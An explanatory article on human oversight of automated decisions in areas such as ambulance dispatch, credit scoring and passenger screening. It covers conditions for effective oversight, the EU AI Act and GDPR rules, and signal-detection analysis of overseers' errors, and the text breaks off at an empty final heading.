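# Human oversight of automated decisions that affect safety, health and fundamental rights

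## What it means for a person to oversee an automated decision

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to watch a computer system and to correct or stop it when its output could do harm. Hospitals rely on it when software reads scans, welfare offices when software checks claims, and car companies when a test vehicle steers itself. These organisations hope that people will catch what machines miss, especially in unusual cases and in questions of fairness. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out the irony that organisations often bring in such systems because people make too many mistakes, and then ask the same people to catch the systems' mistakes.

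Overseeing an automated decision is harder when it affects several interests. A choice that protects one person's health can endanger someone else on the road or treat a third person unfairly, and the overseer may have only seconds to recognise this. Whether one person can manage this depends partly on human attention and judgement, and partly on what the organisation lets that person know and do.

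### The basic terms

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a situation that a computer system makes, or recommends so strongly that people usually follow it. The definition includes recommendations because an organisation can keep a person at the end of the process and conclude that it has automated nothing. The EU's highest court took a stricter view in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that supplies credit scores to banks. It held that a score already counts as an automated decision in so far as the banks give it a determining role in granting credit (Court of Justice of the EU, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023).

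A decision can become automated in practice when staff habitually follow a program's recommendations. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a program that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the program, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions. The EDPS does not count every recommendation as an automated decision, but it advises organisations to treat a system as automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The system does not have to involve AI, since a set of fixed rules can also automate a decision.

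The overseer is the person whose job is to monitor the system and to correct or stop it. Overriding an output means rejecting, changing or reversing it. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it.

Overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Carelessness is one cause, but Sterz and colleagues note that the bias also becomes more likely when a system works well, because a busy person then has good reason to focus on other things.

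Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight must protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's first recital, in the Council of the EU's text, refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers many rights, including privacy and non-discrimination.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person overseeing an automated decision is usually described as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but these names explain little. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by what happens if the person does nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision is made without their action, and on the loop if the decision is made anyway but they could have blocked or changed it.

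Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published an influential scale of automation in 2000. At one level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the next level up, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Baum and Laux see this single step as a change in the kind of role the person has. A distracted person holds up every decision if the system needs approval, but lets every decision through if it only allows a veto.

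A person can be in the loop or on the loop without checking anything. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without looking at it is in the loop, but Baum and Laux would not call that oversight. They reserve the word for the work of people on the loop who are ready and able to step in. That work includes watching sound decisions without changing them.

Many jobs mix the two positions. The driver of a partly self-driving car chooses the destination, without which the car would not set off, and can also take the wheel from a system that would otherwise keep driving. Baum and Laux warn that a person who helps to run a process loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. But sometimes nobody else is available, so the word "overseer" has to cover people in both positions.

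### An example: one dispatcher and a ranking of emergency calls

In a hypothetical ambulance control room, software transcribes emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. It uses five levels modeled on those of Danish dispatchers, which the 2025 trial *Video Streaming or Telephone Communication During Emergency Medical Services Dispatch Calls* describes. A level A call is life-threatening and gets an ambulance immediately, with lights and sirens. A level B call gets one within 30 minutes, and a call at the lowest level gets none. One dispatcher oversees the ranking. It takes effect after 20 seconds unless she changes it, so she is on the loop for most calls. A helicopter leaves only if she approves it, so she is in the loop for that decision.

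A man with a strong accent calls about his mother on a poor line. He says that her chest is tight, but the transcript reads "her dress is tight", and the software puts the call at level B. The dispatcher can hear that he is frightened.

If the mother is having a heart attack, she needs a level A response. But an ambulance driving fast in heavy, wet traffic puts its crew and other road users in some danger, and the transcript alone doesn't justify that risk. Equal treatment is a separate concern, because a caller with a local accent who used the same words would have got level A straight away. The dispatcher could keep the man on the line until she is sure. That might spare the crew an unnecessary high-speed drive, but the mother would wait minutes longer, and if this became routine, callers without a local accent would always wait longer than the rest. She could instead move every call she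 finds hard to follow up to level A, but then crews would speed to minor injuries such as sprained ankles, and fewer ambulances would be free for other people.

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found a growing number of studies on decision-support software for dispatch, and call for tests of its safety and equity under real conditions before ambulance services adopt it routinely. Dispatch is difficult even without software. *DispatchMAS*, a paper on simulated dispatch, lists vague symptoms, the variety of languages, heavy mental load and distressed callers among the causes of dispatchers' mistakes. The EU classifies decision-support software for dispatch as high-risk. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* suggest that this applies even when the software only alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening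 case and the call-taker decides its priority.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A dispatcher's presence in the room does little to ensure effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive from it four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is the ability to change the outcome. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider. A stop button that does not work gives no power, and neither does an objection that the organisation routinely ignores. An option still counts if it is costly, such as halting a whole production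 line. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the British exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power over how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. This knowledge can be incomplete as long as it is enough for the task. The dispatcher needs to hear the call as well as read the transcript, and it would help her to know that the software performs poorly with some accents. Courts in the Basque Country use a tool that scores the risk of severe violence between partners, and the EDPS reports that judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores.

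Sterz and colleagues define self-control as a person's ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep removes this ability, and a job too dull for any normal person to concentrate on can do the same. Even a worker who hits the stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a robot would have injured a colleague, counts as being in control. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was there to intervene, but she was watching a television show on her phone. US accident investigators also faulted Uber for doing too little to guard against such distraction.

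Finally, the overseer's intentions fit the role if she wants to reduce the risks and gives other people's interests due weight. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overturns the high rankings of applicants of colour. Such a person may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job needs. Real cases are usually less extreme. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but the EDPS writes that many passed them on without a proper check, under targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

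All of this is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues call an overseer effective when she is effective enough for her setting. They do not specify how much is enough, and they deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" vague so that one definition can apply in both a factory and a court. On their account, power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions.

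The list is a conceptual analysis and does not predict how often real overseers will succeed. It is most useful for helping an organisation work out where to look when oversight has failed. It is less helpful when the protected interests conflict. The dispatcher may want to reduce risk and still not know whether the mother or the ambulance crew should bear more of it. Sterz and colleagues ask only that she take other interests into account "in a suitable way".

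### Judging oversight by its results

Human oversight can also be defined by what it achieves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition drawn up after a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

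The word "deliberate" excludes oversight that happens by luck. The organisation has to assign the role and train the person for it, so a paramedic who happens to notice an odd ranking is not an overseer. The definition also allows the work to be spread across several people and levels of an organisation.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for successful oversight. The lowest requires the person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second also requires her to spot bad outputs while the system seems to be working, and to decide whether to override them. The highest requires her to correct bad outputs and trust good ones well enough that she and the system together outperform either alone.

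A dispatcher could meet the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues reasonably well and still fail when judged by results. Her corrections might send out so many crews at speed that new road injuries cancelled out the benefit to patients. An assessment of results therefore has to cover safety, health and fundamental rights, including any harm the overseer causes.

### The steps of the job

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then returns to monitoring because the intervention may have changed the situation. When a decision involves several interests, a slightly different list of tasks is more useful. The overseer has to receive the information, detect the problem, weigh the interests and act in time.

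Each step can fail. The recording of the call may reach the dispatcher late or be in a different program from the ranking. She may have the recording but not notice that a tight dress is a strange reason to call an ambulance. If she does notice, she may give the wet roads too much or too little weight. She may also reach the right answer but be unable to act on it because the 20 seconds are over, she lacks permission to change the level, or no ambulance is free.

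Suppose that each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the one before it succeeded. The figures are illustrative and come from no study. Take 1,000 calls that the software has ranked dangerously low. The dispatcher receives the information she needs in 900 of them, detects the problem in 810, weighs the interests correctly in 729 and changes the ranking in time in 656. So she stops

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

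or about 66%, of the harmful outputs, and 344 calls go through uncorrected. The multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent, since each 90% counts only the calls that got through the step before. It does leave out lucky corrections, where she raises a call for the wrong reason, and it also leaves out the sound rankings that she spoils.

To stop 90% of the harmful outputs, the dispatcher would have to succeed about 97.4% of the time at every step. A single weak step also limits how many she can stop. If she detects only half of the problems and succeeds 90% of the time at each of the other three steps, she stops about 36% of the harmful outputs. Even if she performed those three steps perfectly, she would stop only 50%.

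## What the law asks of the overseer

The dispatcher controls only part of this chain. The company that supplies the software and the ambulance service that uses it decide whether the recording reaches her in time, how many seconds she has and whether she may change a level. European law places most of its duties on them. The two most important laws here are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not apply yet. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and restricts decisions in which no person takes part.

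### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in foreseeable ways. If tired dispatchers predictably let the 20 seconds run out, the provider therefore arguably has to plan for that. Oversight is meant in particular to address risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

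The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build a measure into the system or identify one for the deployer to carry out. In the control room, the provider would build in the 20-second delay and the button for changing a level, while the ambulance service would apply a rule about breaks. In both cases the provider has to identify the measure before the system goes on sale, which may be long before anyone knows what a particular control room is like.

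The fourth paragraph lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table paraphrases the wording the European Commission published after the July 2026 amendments and applies it to the dispatcher.

| Article 14(4) | The overseer can | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the transcription is weaker with some accents |
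| (b) | remain aware of automation bias | She remembers that she tends to accept a level B because the software is usually right |
| (c) | interpret the output correctly | She can tell whether level B means "probably not life-threatening" or "the software was unsure" |
| (d) | decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She moves the mother's call to level A |
| (e) | intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She switches off the ranking without losing the calls that are waiting |

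Most of the abilities on this list correspond to conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues. Abilities (a) and (c) concern knowledge, (d) and (e) concern the power to change the outcome, and (b) relates to self-control. Article 14 has no counterpart to their condition of fitting intentions, so a prejudiced overseer could have all five abilities. The list also leaves out the ability to weigh one interest against another.

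A stop button is simplest where stopping is safe, as with a factory robot, which usually injures nobody when it stands still. If an emergency dispatcher halts the automated ranking of calls, however, callers may wait in the order they called, and a person with a heart attack could wait behind someone with a sprained ankle. The provider would have to work out a safe state for a service that cannot pause.

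### What the deployer has to add

Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. A provider can build in a button that lets the dispatcher change a level, but only her employer can give her the authority to use it. The article does not mention time for oversight, although "support" could include it.

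Other parts of the article, set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, apply to the whole organisation. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. The dispatcher may be the first to notice that callers with strong accents keep being placed at level B. But the ambulance service has the duty to suspend the software, and Article 26 does not set up a route for her observation to reach the manager who can suspend it.

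Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. It covers many of the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. In the May 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how human oversight will work, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

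A public ambulance service would have to describe the dispatcher's role and name the groups that the ranking is likely to affect, which should include callers with strong accents. It would not have to show that dispatchers catch the ranking's errors. The danger to crews on wet roads is harder to fit into an assessment of fundamental rights, although the right to life could cover it.

### What the text leaves open

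Article 14 lists health, safety and fundamental rights without ranking them. If they conflict, the Act has no rule on whether the overseer, her manager or the provider decides which comes first. It gives even less guidance on fairness. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) finds five mentions of fairness in the Act's 144 pages and no definition in the binding part.

Article 14 also leaves the number of overseers open. It refers to "natural persons", but the plural does not by itself require two people for each decision. Only the fifth paragraph sets a number, requiring at least two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems. Otherwise, Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. One dispatcher per shift could satisfy the text, and so could one for three control rooms if somebody judged that proportionate to the risk. Corrêa and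 colleagues also criticise the lack of a provision on how long human oversight should last.

There is a case for leaving these questions open, because the same article has to cover exam software, border control and medical devices, and a fixed ranking would often fail to resolve a conflict. "Safety first" would not help the dispatcher, who has to weigh the patient's safety against the ambulance crew's. Courts usually handle such conflicts case by case through proportionality analysis, which can take months. The dispatcher has 20 seconds, so if neither the provider nor the ambulance service has decided in advance how much risk to a crew a doubtful call justifies, she will in practice decide it herself.

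### Who has to deal with automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names any cognitive bias. They mainly object that the Act makes the wrong organisation responsible for dealing with automation bias, or at least only one of the two that should share the responsibility.

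Article 14 obliges the provider to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this choice to EU product safety law, which focuses on the company that supplies a product. Psychologists, however, have linked the bias to many causes, including the design of the screen and the information on it, which the provider controls. The deployer has far more influence over other causes, such as tiredness, training, workload, the difficulty of the task, the social environment and whether people have to answer for the results. A software company can put a warning on the dispatcher's screen, but the ambulance service decides how many calls she handles and how long her shift lasts.

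The mismatch is partial, since a better screen can reduce the bias. But Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply notify overseers that the bias exists. They argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a provider therefore has to find out whether its measures work. They also argue that deployers share the duty, because the "competence, training and authority" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, a reading they call plausible. A deployer could dispute this reading, since Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

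The Act warns against relying too much on a system but not against algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program even when it is more accurate than a person. To be safe, a provider might therefore design its system so that overseers object too often. A dispatcher who moved every unclear call up to level A would show no automation bias but would make things worse for crews and other patients. Laux and Ruschemeier think the one-sided wording may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as humans make the decisions.

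Enforcement would be difficult in any case. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine, but awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that automation bias caused it. To prove that, an authority would need to examine many decisions or run an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mostly on expert witnesses, who could examine the records for signs of inattention. One sign would be time stamps showing that a dispatcher accepted hundreds of rankings within a second or two each.

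Proving a bias also requires some idea of the right answer, and for fundamental rights people may disagree about what that is. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research on hiring. A provider states that its software selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software invites three women and four men. The ratio is

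0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75,

which is below the provider's limit. One more invitation to a woman would raise it to 1. The overseer may reasonably conclude that such small numbers show nothing, and EU non-discrimination law does not oblige her to adopt the provider's 80% rule. If she lets the result stand, an investigator could not easily tell whether she deferred to the software or used her own judgement.

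Article 14 does not apply to a system on the Annex III list if the provider concludes from its own assessment, under Article 6(3), that the system poses no significant risk. A provider might conclude this because the system is not meant to replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that people may rely too heavily on a tool that is only supposed to support them, so automation bias can undermine the reason for the exemption.

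### When the rules will apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few weeks before that date, the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its recitals give the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, which include dispatch software. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that Annex I covers, such as safety components subject to EU product law.

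The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to support its development, and the Future of Privacy Forum quotes a new sentence that exempts them from guaranteeing any particular level for any individual. The stricter rule for overseers of high-risk systems remains. In Eduverse's copy of the amended text, *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have competence, training and authority.

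Much of the practical detail will come from harmonised standards, which are technical documents that companies can choose to follow. A provider that follows one with the right legal status is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects on which the Commission has requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in July, which covers quality management. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

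The oversight standard is less advanced. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, listed it as under development in July. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October. The draft may change little. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI standards can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, and comments are then held over for the next version.

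The contents list that DIN published has entries for several matters that Article 14 omits or leaves vague, including the time an overseer has to react, what to do when nobody could intervene in real time, and testing for automation bias as well as awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier had suggested that standards should refer to current research on the bias, and they described testing each oversight arrangement as a possible but expensive gold standard. The clause headed "Overload and conflict" takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for a method of weighing interests. The draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it may do little about causes of automation bias that only deployers control.

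The Commission has issued or promised guidance on many parts of the Act, including prohibited practices, transparency and the classification of high-risk systems. None of the guidance on the Future of Privacy Forum's list is specifically about Article 14.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Until December 2027, the main general rule in force is Article 22 of the GDPR. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) describes it as a right that works as a general prohibition. An organisation may not make a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data that has legal effects for someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with the person's explicit consent, or authorised by EU or national law. Under the first two exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention,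 give their point of view and contest the decision.

A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee merely approves everything the program produces. Under guidelines that EU data protection regulators issued in 2017, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, so the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the program's output. Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no quality requirements for the person's own decision-making. She adds that an organisation that claims to have a person involved may decide that Article 22 does not apply and that it need not tell people about the automation. People who do not know about the automation can hardly challenge that claim.

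The Court of Justice examined such a claim in the SCHUFA case, decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court saw that this would leave a gap, because the bank, which made the formal decision, could not explain how the score came about, while SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duties under Article 22. It therefore counted the score itself as an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. Whether a bank does so is a question of fact that depends on how its staff behave.

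Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still make decisions that count as automated under the GDPR. A bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority to depart from the automated score. If they nearly always followed it, the score would still determine the result.

The two laws also require different kinds of involvement. Baum and Laux see oversight under Article 14 as the work of someone on the loop, but note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a person in the loop. The dispatcher is on the loop for most calls. She may be an effective overseer under Article 14, but the decisions on calls she never had time to hear look solely automated under Article 22. The ambulance service would then need one of the exceptions to Article 22, most likely a law that authorises the practice.

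### Changes to the rule in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, in a separate part of its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. The proposal would also settle a dispute about contracts by allowing an organisation to treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A bank could then automate a loan decision without having to explain why a loan officer could not make it, although the applicant could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

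The UK, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

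The British definition puts into statute a word that in the EU comes from regulators' guidance, but the Act does not spell out the authority and competence that the EU guidelines require. Whether a person's involvement meets the definition also matters less in the UK, because organisations there may generally make solely automated decisions as long as they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. British law therefore relies less on a person checking each decision beforehand and more on one reviewing it after a complaint. Later review may work for a loan decision, but it would be of little use to a patient whose ambulance came too late.

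### Human review of airline passengers

In June 2022, the Court of Justice described the overseer's task more fully in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a case about airline passengers. Under an EU directive, airlines send passenger name records, the data from people's bookings, to a special unit in each country. The unit's computers compare the records with police databases and criteria that are supposed to indicate terrorism or serious crime. An officer has to examine every match individually before the unit passes it on to the police or other authorities.

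This check matters because a correct match may prevent an attack, but a false one exposes an innocent traveller's data and may lead to questioning at the border. Criteria that look neutral can also single out people of a particular origin. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system as a violation of privacy. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It noted that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated checks in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches when officers examined their cases individually.

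The figure shows why the Court considered the human check indispensable, but it does not measure how well officers did the job. It is based on their own conclusions, so it does not show how many people they wrongly cleared or wrongly passed on. It also excludes dangerous passengers whom the computers never flagged, because officers had no match to examine.

An officer may have to protect security, privacy and equal treatment at once, but the Court requires member states to work out in advance how she should do it. They have to lay down clear and precise rules for the examination, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match points to someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Officers must also check that the automated processing did not discriminate. The units have to keep records so that others can verify whether the examination was lawful, and where an officer's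 conclusion differs from the computer's, the authorities should give preference to the officer's. Article 14 of the AI Act contains no comparable instruction for the ambulance service.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. They reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a system had flagged a particular passenger, which could make the individual examination pointless. An officer who cannot find out the reason for a match cannot check whether it was discriminatory.

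## Detecting an output that is wrong, dangerous or unfair

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong before she can apply rules for resolving a conflict between interests. She needs cues to notice it, such as an odd phrase in a transcript, fear in a caller's voice or a low confidence score beside a ranking. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can succeed only if a cue is available and the overseer both picks it out and interprets it correctly. The cues that reach her are rarely conclusive. For example, many frightened callers turn out to have a minor injury such as a sprained ankle.

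### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists first developed signal detection theory to study how people perceive physical signals such as tones, and now also use it to analyse judgements on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to human oversight. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors the overseer has to detect.

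In this theory, every output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad outputs give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the two distributions overlap. They are usually modelled as two bell curves of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, so an overseer with a d′ of zero cannot tell bad outputs from sound ones. She objects when the evidence passes a threshold, and the criterion, c, is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means she needs strong evidence before she objects.

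Both numbers follow from her hit rate, the share of bad outputs she rejects, and her false alarm rate, the share of sound outputs she wrongly rejects:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(70%) is 0.524 and z(5%) is −1.645.

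Suppose the ambulance software ranks 1,000 calls and gets 20 of them (2%) dangerously wrong. The dispatcher has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%. She catches 14 of the 20 bad rankings and wrongly rejects 49 of the 980 sound ones, so only 14 of her 63 overrides, or 22%, are right. Her scores are

d′ = 0.524 + 1.645 ≈ 2.17 and c = −½ (0.524 − 1.645) ≈ 0.56.

Her c is positive, which means she leans towards accepting the software's rankings. If she leaned neither way, with the same d′, she would catch 86% of the bad rankings but also reject 14% of the sound ones.

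Her overall accuracy would be a poor measure of any of this. She reaches the right result on 945 of the 1,000 calls, while a colleague who accepted everything without looking would be right on 980 but catch no errors. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, simple measures of accuracy often fail to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how cautiously they respond.

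### What happens when bad outputs become rare

The base rate, the share of all outputs that are bad, strongly affects how useful the dispatcher's overrides are. In the table, her hit rate stays at 70% and her false alarm rate at 5% for 10,000 calls, while the quality of the software that ranks the calls varies.

| Bad rankings | Caught | Sound rankings rejected | Overrides that are right | Wrong overrides per right one |
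|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 700 | 450 | 61% | 0.6 |
| 200 (2%) | 140 | 490 | 22% | 3.5 |
| 20 (0.2%) | 14 | 499 | 2.7% | 36 |

The last column also shows when her work does more good than harm, assuming a correct override fully repairs a bad ranking. At a base rate of 2%, it does so only if letting a bad ranking through is more than 3.5 times as harmful as spoiling a sound one. At 0.2%, letting a bad ranking through has to be about 36 times as harmful. A missed heart attack may well be that much worse than a needless high-speed drive, but many misranked calls are far less serious.

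A dispatcher who learns that most of her objections are mistaken has good reason to object less often. If she becomes strict enough that half of her overrides are right, and her ability to tell good rankings from bad stays the same (d′ = 2.17), she catches about 41% of the bad rankings when 2% of rankings are bad, but only about 7% when 0.2% are. Fewer bad rankings still get through with the better software, about 19 in 10,000 calls compared with 118, but her oversight adds almost nothing to its safety.

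### Why each interest needs its own measure

A single d′ and c can hide large differences in how well an overseer detects threats to different interests. Of the 20 bad rankings in the first example, 15 might be dangerous to a patient's health and five might be unfair to the caller. If the dispatcher catches 13 of the dangerous rankings but only one of the unfair ones, her overall hit rate is still 70%. Her sensitivity differs because she has different cues for each kind of problem. Her training covers chest pain, but her screen may not show the state of the roads, and to recognise unfair treatment she would have to know how the software ranks other callers.

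The best criterion also depends on what is at stake. If p is the base rate, the value of c that keeps the total harm lowest is

c = (1/d′) × ln [ (1 − p)/p × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss) ].

With a d′ of 2.17 and a base rate of 2%, the dispatcher's threshold c of 0.56 is about right if a miss does 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a miss does 100 times as much harm, the best c is −0.33. She would then catch 92% of the bad rankings and reject 22% of the sound ones, or about 220 in every 1,000 calls. The right threshold for a possible heart attack would therefore be far too low for a minor injury. It would also send many crews out at speed unnecessarily, which is itself a bad result for them.

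Langer and colleagues stress that an overseer cannot detect unfair outputs without a standard of fairness. In the call about the mother with chest pain, her level B was fair if equal transcripts should get equal levels, because anyone whose transcript mentioned a tight dress would have got it, but unfair if equal symptoms should get equal levels. A dispatcher who objected to it as unfair would score a false alarm under the first standard and a hit under the second.

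Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) knew of no study before their *On Bias in Detecting Bias* that had measured both sensitivity and criterion in people looking for discrimination. They ran five studies, most of them about pay rises at a large company. Participants first learned a rule for deciding from three performance scores whether an employee deserved a rise. They then saw many employees' names, portraits and scores, along with the company's decisions, and flagged the decisions that might be biased. The researchers counted a decision as suspect if it broke the rule, whether it denied a deserved rise or granted an undeserved one.

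The harm a decision caused had a small effect on how well participants distinguished suspect decisions from sound ones, but a large effect on how readily they objected. Expectations about who usually suffers discrimination also affected their readiness to object. An overseer with the same habits would readily object when a decision hurts someone who looks like a typical victim, but would tend not to object to undeserved favours or to unfair decisions that hurt untypical victims. Participants also had the advantage of knowing the rule that defined a fair decision, which few overseers have. Jakob and colleagues note that in real life people often lack both such a rule and a comparable case. For example, someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant may not know how that official treats everyone else.

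### Attention over a long shift

Sensitivity and criterion also change while a person works. In the first major laboratory studies of vigilance, which Mackworth published from 1948, people became less likely to detect brief targets the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often consists of long periods of passive monitoring, which people do badly.

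A reviewer's hit rate can fall because she has become more reluctant to object or less able to spot errors. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, argue that researchers who measure only the share of targets people detect cannot tell whether those people's readiness to respond has changed. Suppose the dispatcher's hit rate drops from 70% to 50% by the end of a shift. If her false alarm rate has also dropped, from 5% to 1.5%, her d′ is still 2.17 and she has only become more reluctant to object. If her false alarm rate is still 5%, her d′ has fallen to 1.64, so she has become worse at telling bad rankings from sound ones. Her manager could correct the reluctance by asking her to object more often, but if she has lost sensitivity, the same request would mostly add false alarms.

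Both changes can happen at once. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* compared the first and last parts of a long visual task performed by 99 young adults. It found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention, in which a person misses even an obvious target. The participants were a convenience sample doing a laboratory task, and people in a control room have more to keep them alert. But a dispatcher loses her only chance to change a ranking if her attention lapses for 20 seconds.

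### Systems that are almost always right

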